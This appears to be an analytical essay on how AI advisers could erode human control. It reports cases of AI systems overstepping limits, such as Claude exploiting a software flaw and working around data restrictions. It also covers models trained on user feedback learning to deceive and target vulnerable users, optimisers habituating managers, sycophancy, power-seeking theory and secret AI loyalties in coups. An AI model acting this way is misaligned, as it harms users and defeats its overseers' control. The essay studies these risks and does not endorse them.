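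Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering. A model learns when it fits people's behaviour as it is, and steers when it changes their behaviour so that its error is lower. Both raise its measured accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still produce forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital's forecasts came true would approve the "long" forecast. To find the problem, somebody would have to forecast "short" for some patients.

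An optimiser's influence on people can also do harm when nothing in its training favours steering them. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model with nearly the lowest possible error. Without those conditions, this result is not guaranteed, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

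Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. In the discharge example, switching the forecast changes the share of long stays by 70 percentage points. If staff ignored the forecast, the change would be zero. The more people defer to a forecast, the more it can steer them, which gives some optimisers a reason to increase deference.

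### A manager who becomes easier to predict

A hypothetical system forecasts 100 of a manager's decisions in each period and scores a point for each correct forecast. While he judges each case independently, it gets 70 right. Once he habitually approves whatever tops the list, it gets 95 right. The system could create this habit by spending one period making recommendations so easy to accept that he stops reading the alternatives. It would score 5 fewer points in that period.

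| | First period | Each later period | Total over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him independent | 70 | 70 | 700 |
| Habituate him | 65 | 95 | 920 |

In this example, an optimiser scores 70 points per period for its forecasts if it leaves a person alone. If it habituates him, it scores 65 in the first period and 95 in each later one. An optimiser that maximises its score over a single period therefore leaves him alone. Over two periods, habituating him scores more, with 160 points against 140, and over ten periods the totals are 920 and 700. Habituating him would still score more over ten periods if the optimiser got every forecast wrong in the first, since the other nine would bring 855 points.

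Patients do not benefit, because the plans at the top of the list are no better than before. But the hospital group sees accuracy rise from 70% to 95% and may conclude that the system has learned to understand its managers.

The example assumes that training links the system's current recommendations to its later scores. Developers of many forecasting systems instead score each forecast separately, so the system gets no credit for making the next one easier. This is probably the best reason to doubt that an ordinary admissions forecast would habituate anyone except by accident.

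Training a system only on immediate results does not guarantee that it will act only for immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners designed to maximise only immediate reward. When the researchers added an outer process that compared several learners over time and copied the more successful ones, learners could start to give up immediate reward to change their surroundings in ways that benefited them later. A vendor could do something similar unintentionally. If it runs ten versions of its software for a year and keeps the one with the best average accuracy, it selects for performance over the whole year, even if it trained every version on single forecasts.

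Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy in which learners were repeatedly moved between environments so that none benefited from the changes it had made. In the hospital group, this would mean rotating versions of the software between sites. Rotation would not help if every version habituated managers, since each would then benefit from the habits the others had created.

### Changing what people want

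A system whose score depends on people's approval can raise that score by giving them more of what they want or by changing what they want. Researchers call changing what people want induced preference change. For example, a manager who spends a year reading plans sorted by cost may come to care more about cost and approve cheap plans that she would once have sent back.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested recommenders on simulated users. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period could learn to shift the users' preferences. When the researchers penalised shifts outside a range they considered safe, the recommenders could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement. The researchers had to build the simulated users so that recommendations could change their preferences.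 The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser will exploit this susceptibility, but not how susceptible real people are.

A system that seeks approval can gain from flattery even within a single conversation. The user's approval comes at once, so the system does not have to give up anything now for a later gain. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and preference models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers use these preference models to train chatbots. The favourable ratings that Claude.ai users gave to potentially disempowering conversations are consistent with this.

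In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. In a booking task, for instance, a model might tell the user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and target them while treating the rest appropriately.

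The problem would be hard to find by sampling, because an inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some of the experiments but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were easier to fool than many real people, and the researchers optimised for their feedback more directly than a careful developer would.

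A real product has shown a milder form of the effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The incident shows that a developer with a strong commercial interest in its product's quality can still miss such an effect before release.

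The number of approvals is a tempting measure for the hospital group because the software records it automatically. A system trained to maximise approvals would have reason to recommend what managers like to approve and to write explanations that discourage questions.

### Why control might serve almost any goal

So far the reason to influence people has come from a particular score, such as accuracy or approval. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that sufficiently advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things because those things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals.

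*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". But survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until the coffee arrives. The paper therefore focuses on systems with broad goals, to which resources and survival would be useful for much longer. By this reasoning, a system that allocates beds for tonight has less to gain from lasting control than one that manages a ministry's budget for a decade.

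*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy sets the agent's action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

In a simple case, an agent chooses once between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door lets the agent pick from three others. If all four rewards come independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door three times in four.

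The theorem starts from any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, so it does not assume that rewards are drawn at random. Four different rewards can be arranged over the four outcomes in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest reward behind the left door and 18 behind the right. Turner and colleagues prove that if the outcomes behind one door include a copy of those behind a second, at least as many arrangements favour the first door as the second. This is what they mean by "most reward functions".

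They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

power of a state = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best achievable reward from that state − reward for being in it)

The average is over the possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state so that the agent gets no credit for where it already is. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power is 0.5 behind the left door, the average of one draw, and 0.75 behind the right door, the average of the highest of three draws.

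An agent that has been switched off stays in one state for ever. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a move that kills the player leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

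An advisory system may be unable to prevent its own shutdown, but similar reasoning applies to what managers will accept. Suppose one manager will sign only plan A and another will sign A, B or C. Whatever its objective, an optimiser can do at least as well with the second manager. If the plans' rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.5 with the first manager and 0.75 with the second. This average gain is the same whether the objective is short waits, low costs or well-rested nurses. A deferential manager is therefore useful for nearly any goal, including the hospital group's actual goals.

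### From optimal policies to trained systems

This theorem is far from a prediction about trained software. Turner and colleagues point out that their results cover only optimal policies in finite settings where the agent can observe everything. Even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues still expect their main conclusions to generalise, because developers are trying to bring systems closer to the optimum. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports later extensions of the results to some non-optimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals.

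Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments, including this theorem, do not justify the fear of an AI takeover. An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Even an agent that does pursue power may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity.

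The question of degree matters less for the hospital group, because a modest tendency to encourage deference would be enough for a system to take over much of the managers' real authority, without any catastrophe. But Thorstad's distinction between usefulness and pursuit also applies here. An optimiser would benefit from deferential managers, but this does not show that it will make them deferential. Its developers may have penalised doing so, or its training may never have linked its advice to managers' later habits.

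Thorstad also questions whether the rearranged rewards are relevant to any actual agent. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2. It will shut itself down even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on, because it acts on the values it has. The number of rearrangements that favour staying on would matter if a slightly different training run could easily have produced one of them, but the theorem does not show that. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

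Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, because a sophisticated agent would value these harmless states about equally.

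This objection seems strong. In the two-door example, a modeller could describe the outcome on the left as five slightly different ones. The best of the eight outcomes would then be on the left five times in eight, although nothing in the world had changed. One can reply that near-identical outcomes should have near-identical rewards, but then the result depends on which rewards are realistic as well as on the number of options.

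*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a more moderate view. It defends the idea that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, but also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can be used to rank all of an agent's options. The theory may therefore make no prediction about many of an agent's choices. The paper argues that the theory predicts behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A bed-planning system has no such opportunity, so the theory predicts least well for the kind of adviser that most organisations use.

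There is still evidence that training can produce unintended goals. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks such failures are typical of simple systems that cannot understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

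That is some evidence that language models interpret instructions better than older systems did. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence about how it will behave after training on a different reward. Williams and colleagues trained language models on user feedback, and the models learned to mislead people. A system can accurately represent what people would object to and still act on whatever its training reinforced.

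The theorem is therefore a reason to look for power-seeking, but it does not give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power. The experiments on approval and preference change are better evidence for the hospital group, because they show a system learning the behaviour and identify the reward that produces it.

### Whether an adviser that only advises has the same incentive

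If an AI that acts might seek control, one answer is to build AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and how it compares with the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, displays the route it has calculated, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

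Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would tend to turn into agents for two reasons. The first is that a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so competitors who remove the person will gain an advantage. The second is that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will become more capable than one that passively receives data. Developers who want the best tool may build an agent to get it.

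General-purpose models have developed largely as Gwern expected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on servers and filling in forms on real websites, which goes well beyond displaying a route. But narrow tools are still in use. The NHS uses one to forecast emergency admissions, and local teams still decide how to allocate staff and beds. The economic argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, and weaker where an organisation needs someone to answer for the decision.

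The debate mostly concerns whether tools will remain tools, but one that does may still have reason to influence its user. The system in the habituation example only gives advice, yet over ten periods it gains 220 points by changing the manager. Karnofsky's driver is fairly safe because she can see the map, knows where she wants to go and soon finds out whether the route was good. A manager with a two-year budget plan has none of these advantages to the same degree. The plan might also increase her dependence, for example by cutting spending on training for the people who can plan beds by hand.

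Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, describe a case in which the incentive to push a decision disappears. In their model, a user consults an AI system and then acts. The system's payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, but not on what the user decides or what happens afterwards, so, they write, "there can be no temptation to persuade". The adviser in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, by contrast, might aim to win as many approvals as possible.

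Such an adviser can still be useless. In one of their examples, a user can buy a safe product worth 0 or a risky one that has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. If she knows nothing more, the risky product is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25 on average, so she buys the safe one.

The adviser has information on both features but can mention only one, and must do so truthfully. Its developers trained it to seem as helpful as possible to the user, measured by how much the fact it mentions should improve her expected result. Mentioning a bad feature scores zero, because she would have chosen the safe product anyway. Mentioning a good feature scores 0.5, because the risky product would then seem worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1. The adviser therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one.

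A rational user recognises this strategy. When she hears about a good feature, she can conclude only that the two features are not both bad. Three equally likely cases remain, and the risky product is worth 2 in one of them and −1 in the other two, which averages 0. She therefore gains nothing on average from the advice, even though it is always true. If the adviser instead mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, she would buy the risky product only when both features were good, and would gain 0.5 on average from advice of the same length.

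Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this distortion by waiting until users have acted before asking how satisfied they are. That would stop rewarding advice that merely sounds good at the time. But the score would then depend on what happens after the conversation, so the system would again have a reason to influence the user's behaviour. A manager may be satisfied with last winter's plan because it worked, or because the system's later summaries described it favourably.

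Training a system on objective results can also give it a reason to influence people. If developers train it on recorded waiting times, it scores better when managers accept its plans, provided that the plans are better than theirs. Even a system with the right objective would then have reason to make managers more deferential. It would serve them well as long as its plans remained good, but they would be less likely to notice if that changed. A system that only gives advice lacks the most direct means of control, but it still has an incentive to influence people if anything in its training depends on what they do next. Some researchers have proposed advisers designed to avoid this kind of dependence.

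### What current models have done

Anthropic's October 2026 report gives some idea of how a leading model behaves when a restriction blocks its task. In evaluations and internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

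These cases fit a modest version of the instrumental argument, since access to data and computers helps with many tasks. They are poor evidence that Claude seeks power in general. A model trained to finish tasks may have learned to get past obstacles, and none of Anthropic's four categories of behaviour involves an attempt to gain lasting control or make people more dependent.

Concealed aims would be harder to detect. The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning aims that seriously conflict with what the developers intended, is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe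 their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. But reviewers who see only a developer's own report can test its reasoning more easily than the evidence behind it.

The part of Anthropic's case that rests on models' limited capabilities becomes less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its assessment. The case also has little bearing on an adviser that habituates its managers, because habituating them requires no covert planning and little capability. In the example, the system needs only a history in which some kinds of recommendation led to better scores later, and a training process that picks up the pattern.

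## Who ends up with control when reliance spreads

Managers who stop checking an AI system's advice lose real authority, but it isn't obvious who gains it. It might pass to the AI system, to the vendor, or to an executive who no longer needs her staff's cooperation. It's also possible that nobody gains it, and the organisation keeps producing decisions that no person or machine can control.

These cases look alike from the outside because the same manager signs the same plan. One way to tell them apart is to find out who could change the decisions by adopting a different goal. In the hospital group, for example, the board, the vendor and the staff might each try to change the bed plans so that elderly patients stay near their families.

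| Who has control | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The AI system | People change its instructions, and it adjusts its advice so that the old outcomes return |
| The vendor | Its updates shift decisions at many customers at once, and no customer can reverse the shift |
| An executive | Her instructions take effect even when the staff who used to carry them out object |
| Nobody | Everyone tries to change the outcomes, and no one can do so reliably |

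More than one answer can be right. The vendor might determine which incidents count as urgent while the chief executive determines the budget.

Software can also determine a decision without being in control of it. The hospital group's scoring formula ignores nurses' night shifts. If the board adds a term for them and the plans change, then the board had the power to control this all along and hadn't used it. The system would have control only if it worked against the correction, for instance by writing summaries that made the new plans look expensive. Whether training would produce this kind of power-seeking is disputed. An organisation could look for it by changing the objective at some randomly chosen sites and checking whether outcomes there drift back.

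Organisations that rely on decision-support systems can each keep control of their own decisions while losing control of the combined result. Suppose five hospitals each use a system that recommends turning ambulances away when it forecasts a full emergency department. On a busy night all five turn ambulances away, and each hospital's forecast changes as patients diverted from the others arrive. Each hospital can still change its own rule, but none can decide how long ambulances in the region will wait.

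### A shared vendor: the RealPage case

A dispute over rents in the United States shows what can happen when many organisations take advice from one vendor. RealPage, a Texas software company, collected landlords' data on rents, leases and occupancy, much of it not public. Its software used the data to recommend rents, though landlords could charge a different amount.

How often landlords rejected RealPage's rent recommendations is disputed. *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (ProPublica, 2022) cited former RealPage employees who said that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. RealPage replied that its customers were free to reject the recommendations and often did. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software made it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. Landlords could set the software to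 accept recommendations automatically within certain limits, but staff who wanted a different rent had to justify it.

The department mainly alleged that competing landlords had shared private data through RealPage and used it to align their rents. It also accused RealPage of unlawfully monopolising the market for such software, and said the company held about 80% of that market. RealPage denied breaking the law. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms added an average of $70 a month to the rent of apartments whose landlords used them. Higher rents alone would not prove coordination, since good software might also raise rents by detecting demand sooner than a person would.

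In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends rents, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The company paid no fine to the department and admitted no wrongdoing.

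Landlords bought RealPage's software to increase their revenue, and its objective probably suited them well, so their use of it does not show that RealPage controlled the rents. If the allegations are true, landlords as a group gained control over rents, because they could charge rents that competition would have prevented. Tenants lost the benefit of that competition, and leasing agents lost some of their discretion. One of the software's developers told ProPublica that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated prices.

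A vendor can therefore shift control from one group to another without keeping much for itself. The settlement offers a partial test of how much the software's design mattered. If rents fell after the changes in cities where many landlords used the software, compared with cities where few did, that would suggest the vendor's choices had been setting prices. Landlords need not have accepted most recommendations for this to happen. If the software recommended an extra $40 a month and landlords accepted half the time, the average rent would still rise by $20, assuming they otherwise left the rent unchanged.

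RealPage's software had a narrow task, while a general-purpose model may advise hospitals, banks and ministries at the same time. Park's experiments suggest that the vendor's training limits how far any of these organisations can change the model's advice. They could end up making similar decisions without sharing data or agreeing on anything.

### An executive who needs fewer people

An executive can gain control without any new formal power if AI takes over work she used to need other people for. A chief executive who wanted to hide long waiting times would once have needed analysts to alter the figures, planners to rearrange the lists and managers to sign them. Any of these people could have refused, stalled or told a journalist.

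Suppose a chief executive's plan needs 20 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that never refuses replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%, even though the chief executive is no more persuasive and each remaining person is just as likely to refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, which gave many people a chance to stop them. Advanced AI could do that work instead. Davidson and colleagues are concerned that heads of state, military leaders or the heads of AI companies could use it to seize power, and they describe three ways this could happen.

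- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then use in government or the armed forces. If those systems helped to develop their successors, the loyalty might pass to the next generation.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, cyberattacks and weapons development.

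The argument depends on three conditions. AI must be able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, including some who use force. It must also do what the plotters want, so making AI reliably obedient would not remove the danger and may increase it. The plotters' opponents must either lack equally good AI or notice the plot too late to use it.

Advisory systems in hospitals are far from meeting these conditions. Nurses still have to move the patients, and if they refuse, a chief executive cannot control the wards through the bed list alone. Courts, regulators and journalists can also intervene from outside.

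The AI might also refuse, since many developers train their models to reject harmful requests. The vendor's limits would then be beneficial. But 20 copies of one model are not independent checks. In the example above, if all the copies refuse or comply together, the chance that none refuses is 90%, compared with 12% for 20 independent people. Changing the model's instructions could also remove all the refusals at once.

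One could check whether control is passing to executives by counting how many people have to cooperate before an instruction takes effect, and how often their objections change it. A fall in the number of people needed would be a warning sign even if the current executive's instructions were all reasonable.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In these cases somebody may gain from the change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity as a whole could lose control even if nobody plans it and no AI system seizes power.

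1. AI replaces people in work and decisions throughout the economy, culture and the state.
2. These institutions serve people partly because they need them, so they will serve people less well as the need disappears.
3. Competition penalises companies and countries that hold back from replacing people.
4. A loss of human influence in one domain makes it harder to correct losses in the others.
5. The loss may become impossible to reverse.

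Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to secure food or energy because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and other resources. Incentives could produce either outcome even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

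#### Whether AI replaces people

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, despite enormous technological change. But they argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people.

AI has advanced quickly in software development. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

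This is evidence against the idea that people lose their role as soon as a machine can do most of the work. But it doesn't show how much control they have, because a programmer who rejects a design and one who adds a sentence of instructions may both count as steering. If people steered 88% of the changes at a company that made 10,000 a week, 1,200 a week would still have no human contribution. The trend in the steered share, and whether the unsteered changes are minor, would be more informative than a single month's figure.

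#### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. A government needs its citizens' taxes, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US national income, so businesses have to produce what people want. If people no longer earned wages, they would have less to spend.

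Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, so they can pay less attention to their citizens. The evidence on these states is mixed. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

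Pensioners are another difficulty for the claim. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them as an important group because they vote. One can answer that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and that this support might weaken if nobody worked. Still, established rights seem to be able to protect people whose labour an institution doesn't need, at least for a time. The claim is more convincing for countries and companies where people's only leverage is their work.

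#### Whether competition penalises restraint

Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to those that delegate more to AI. Suppose a company pays £20 per decision to have a person review 1,000 decisions. The reviewers catch five errors that would have cost the company £2,000 each. The company spends £20,000 to save £10,000, so it has a reason to stop. If each error would also have cost the public £5,000, the reviews prevented £35,000 of losses in total, and stopping them makes society worse off.

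But by the same calculation, the company and its competitors would keep their reviewers if the law made them pay for the harm to the public. Delegating too early can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, as Klarna found with its customer service. A public hospital faces less competitive pressure than a trading firm, though its budget may have a similar effect. The premise is hardest to counter for rival states, because no common authority can make them all bear the same costs.

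#### Whether one domain can correct another

People might use the state to protect their economic position, or use public opinion to restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between domains can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to shape policy and attitudes to smoking. A remedy may also only shift people's dependence. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on the state, which would no longer need their taxes.

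In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. He regards them as largely deterministic about technology because they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. They may organise against it, resist being pushed, or become attached to it, and different countries may adopt it at different speeds. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

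The RealPage case supports this objection, because the press and the courts corrected a problem in the market. Journalists described the software, tenants and governments sued, and the company agreed to change it. However, more than three years passed between ProPublica's article and the proposed settlement, and the correction needed people who understood the software and had the power to act against it. The case would be less reassuring if the regulators had depended on the same vendor.

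Jedlička's criticism is also somewhat too broad. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, and they try to explain why it might fail with their argument about moving the problem from one domain to another. They also allow for the effects of expectations, since they predict that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. But they do not show that the forces weakening human influence will usually be stronger than the resistance to them.

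Resistance does not always restore control either. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break might come before the AI does. A government that feared it could give itself emergency powers. The mechanisms he describes also include lock-in, which would make the outcome harder to reverse. His paper therefore does more to widen the range of plausible futures than to show that gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

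#### Whether the loss is irreversible

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A loss can rank high on one and low on the other. A faulty update might disrupt every hospital in a country for a day, while a single hospital's dependence on its software might last for decades.

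Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and the word "effectively" is an important qualification. People have recovered influence from very powerful institutions before, but they point out that those institutions still needed people to run them. A government whose soldiers and officials were all machines would not. That extreme case supports the claim of irreversibility, but it assumes that the earlier steps are almost complete. At earlier stages, turning back usually becomes harder over time, and the difficulty can be estimated.

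### Why delegation is hard to revoke

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) starts from principal-agent theory to analyse what happens when a public body delegates work to AI. The theory is about how a principal can control an agent who acts for it and knows things it does not. It usually assumes that the principal sets the terms and can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Governments often buy standard tools from outside vendors, so they have less bargaining power than the theory assumes, and they lose more of it once AI has replaced their own experts.

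Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems that can arise when a government delegates tasks to an AI system. Officials may be unable to assess how the system reaches its results, citizens may lack a way to contest those results, and the government may become too dependent on the system to reverse the delegation. The researchers call this pattern "failure by success" because the early gains encourage wider use before the problems become clear.

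Dependence can grow through reasonable decisions. Suppose the hospital group has 20 people who can plan beds by hand. Three leave each year, and the group does not replace them because the software works well. To leave the vendor, the group would have to spend £1 million on moving its data and £100,000 on recruiting and training each missing planner.

| Years since adoption | Planners left | Cost of leaving |
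|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | £1.0 million |
| 1 | 17 | £1.3 million |
| 3 | 11 | £1.9 million |
| 5 | 5 | £2.5 million |

Suppose the vendor now raises its fee by £400,000 a year. If a rival system would cost what the group paid before, leaving would save the group £2 million over the next five years. After three years it would just be worth leaving, but after five years it would not. The vendor could use the same advantage to refuse a change to the objective, and the group would have to accept any refusal that did it less than £2.5 million of harm. Its dependence would then have given the vendor real authority over how the group treats patients.

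The group would have to pay these costs in the future. Money it has already spent on the system is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover whether it stays or leaves, so a purely rational board would ignore it. But the executives who chose an expensive system may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake, so sunk costs can also delay a decision to leave.

The table also assumes that the group can find 15 people to train and someone to train them. If every hospital has let its planners go, there may be no one left who has done the job in a winter crisis. The whole profession will then have lost the skill, and money alone will not quickly restore it. Hospitals could preserve the skill more cheaply together than alone, but each would prefer the others to pay.

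Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public reacts to delegating government work to AI in a UK survey experiment. Participants read short descriptions of human or AI-supported work in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When a description emphasised AI's efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it emphasised that officials could not assess the system, that citizens could not challenge it or that the government could not easily reverse course, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

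The experiment bears on the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit et al. People seem to notice a loss of control even when they like the results, which might lead them to resist. But if they hear only about the benefits, their trust rises, and governments may take that trust as permission to delegate more. The experiment measured reactions to written descriptions, so it does not show how dependent any government has become or whether people would act on their concern.

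### How experts rated the loss of human agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

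One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their lives or become less able to think for themselves. Of the 272 experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk.

Experts estimated the likelihood of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. With those safeguards, they put the chance that loss of agency would cause a catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, the fifth of which scored 3.44 out of 5.

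Experts gave the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI an average severity of 3.47. They put the chance of catastrophe at 18% without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) and 11% with them. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included this one, making it second of the 24. They therefore seem to have been more worried about control passing to a few people than about people in general losing it, although the two often go together.

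The scale may partly explain the difference. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Managers throughout the economy could lose most of their real authority without any of these happening. Saeri and colleagues note that sudden harms, such as attacks, may be easier to picture on this scale than gradual social change.

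If anything, the probabilities are likely too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and such experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. The ranking of the risks is likely to be more informative than the percentages, but different groups of people rated different risks.

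One of the experts expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. Another put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them, reasoning that low-cost measures would do little about gradual disempowerment. That expert held users primarily responsible, since they choose what to delegate. A third disagreed, placing the main responsibility on developers, whose designs determine how much autonomy users keep.

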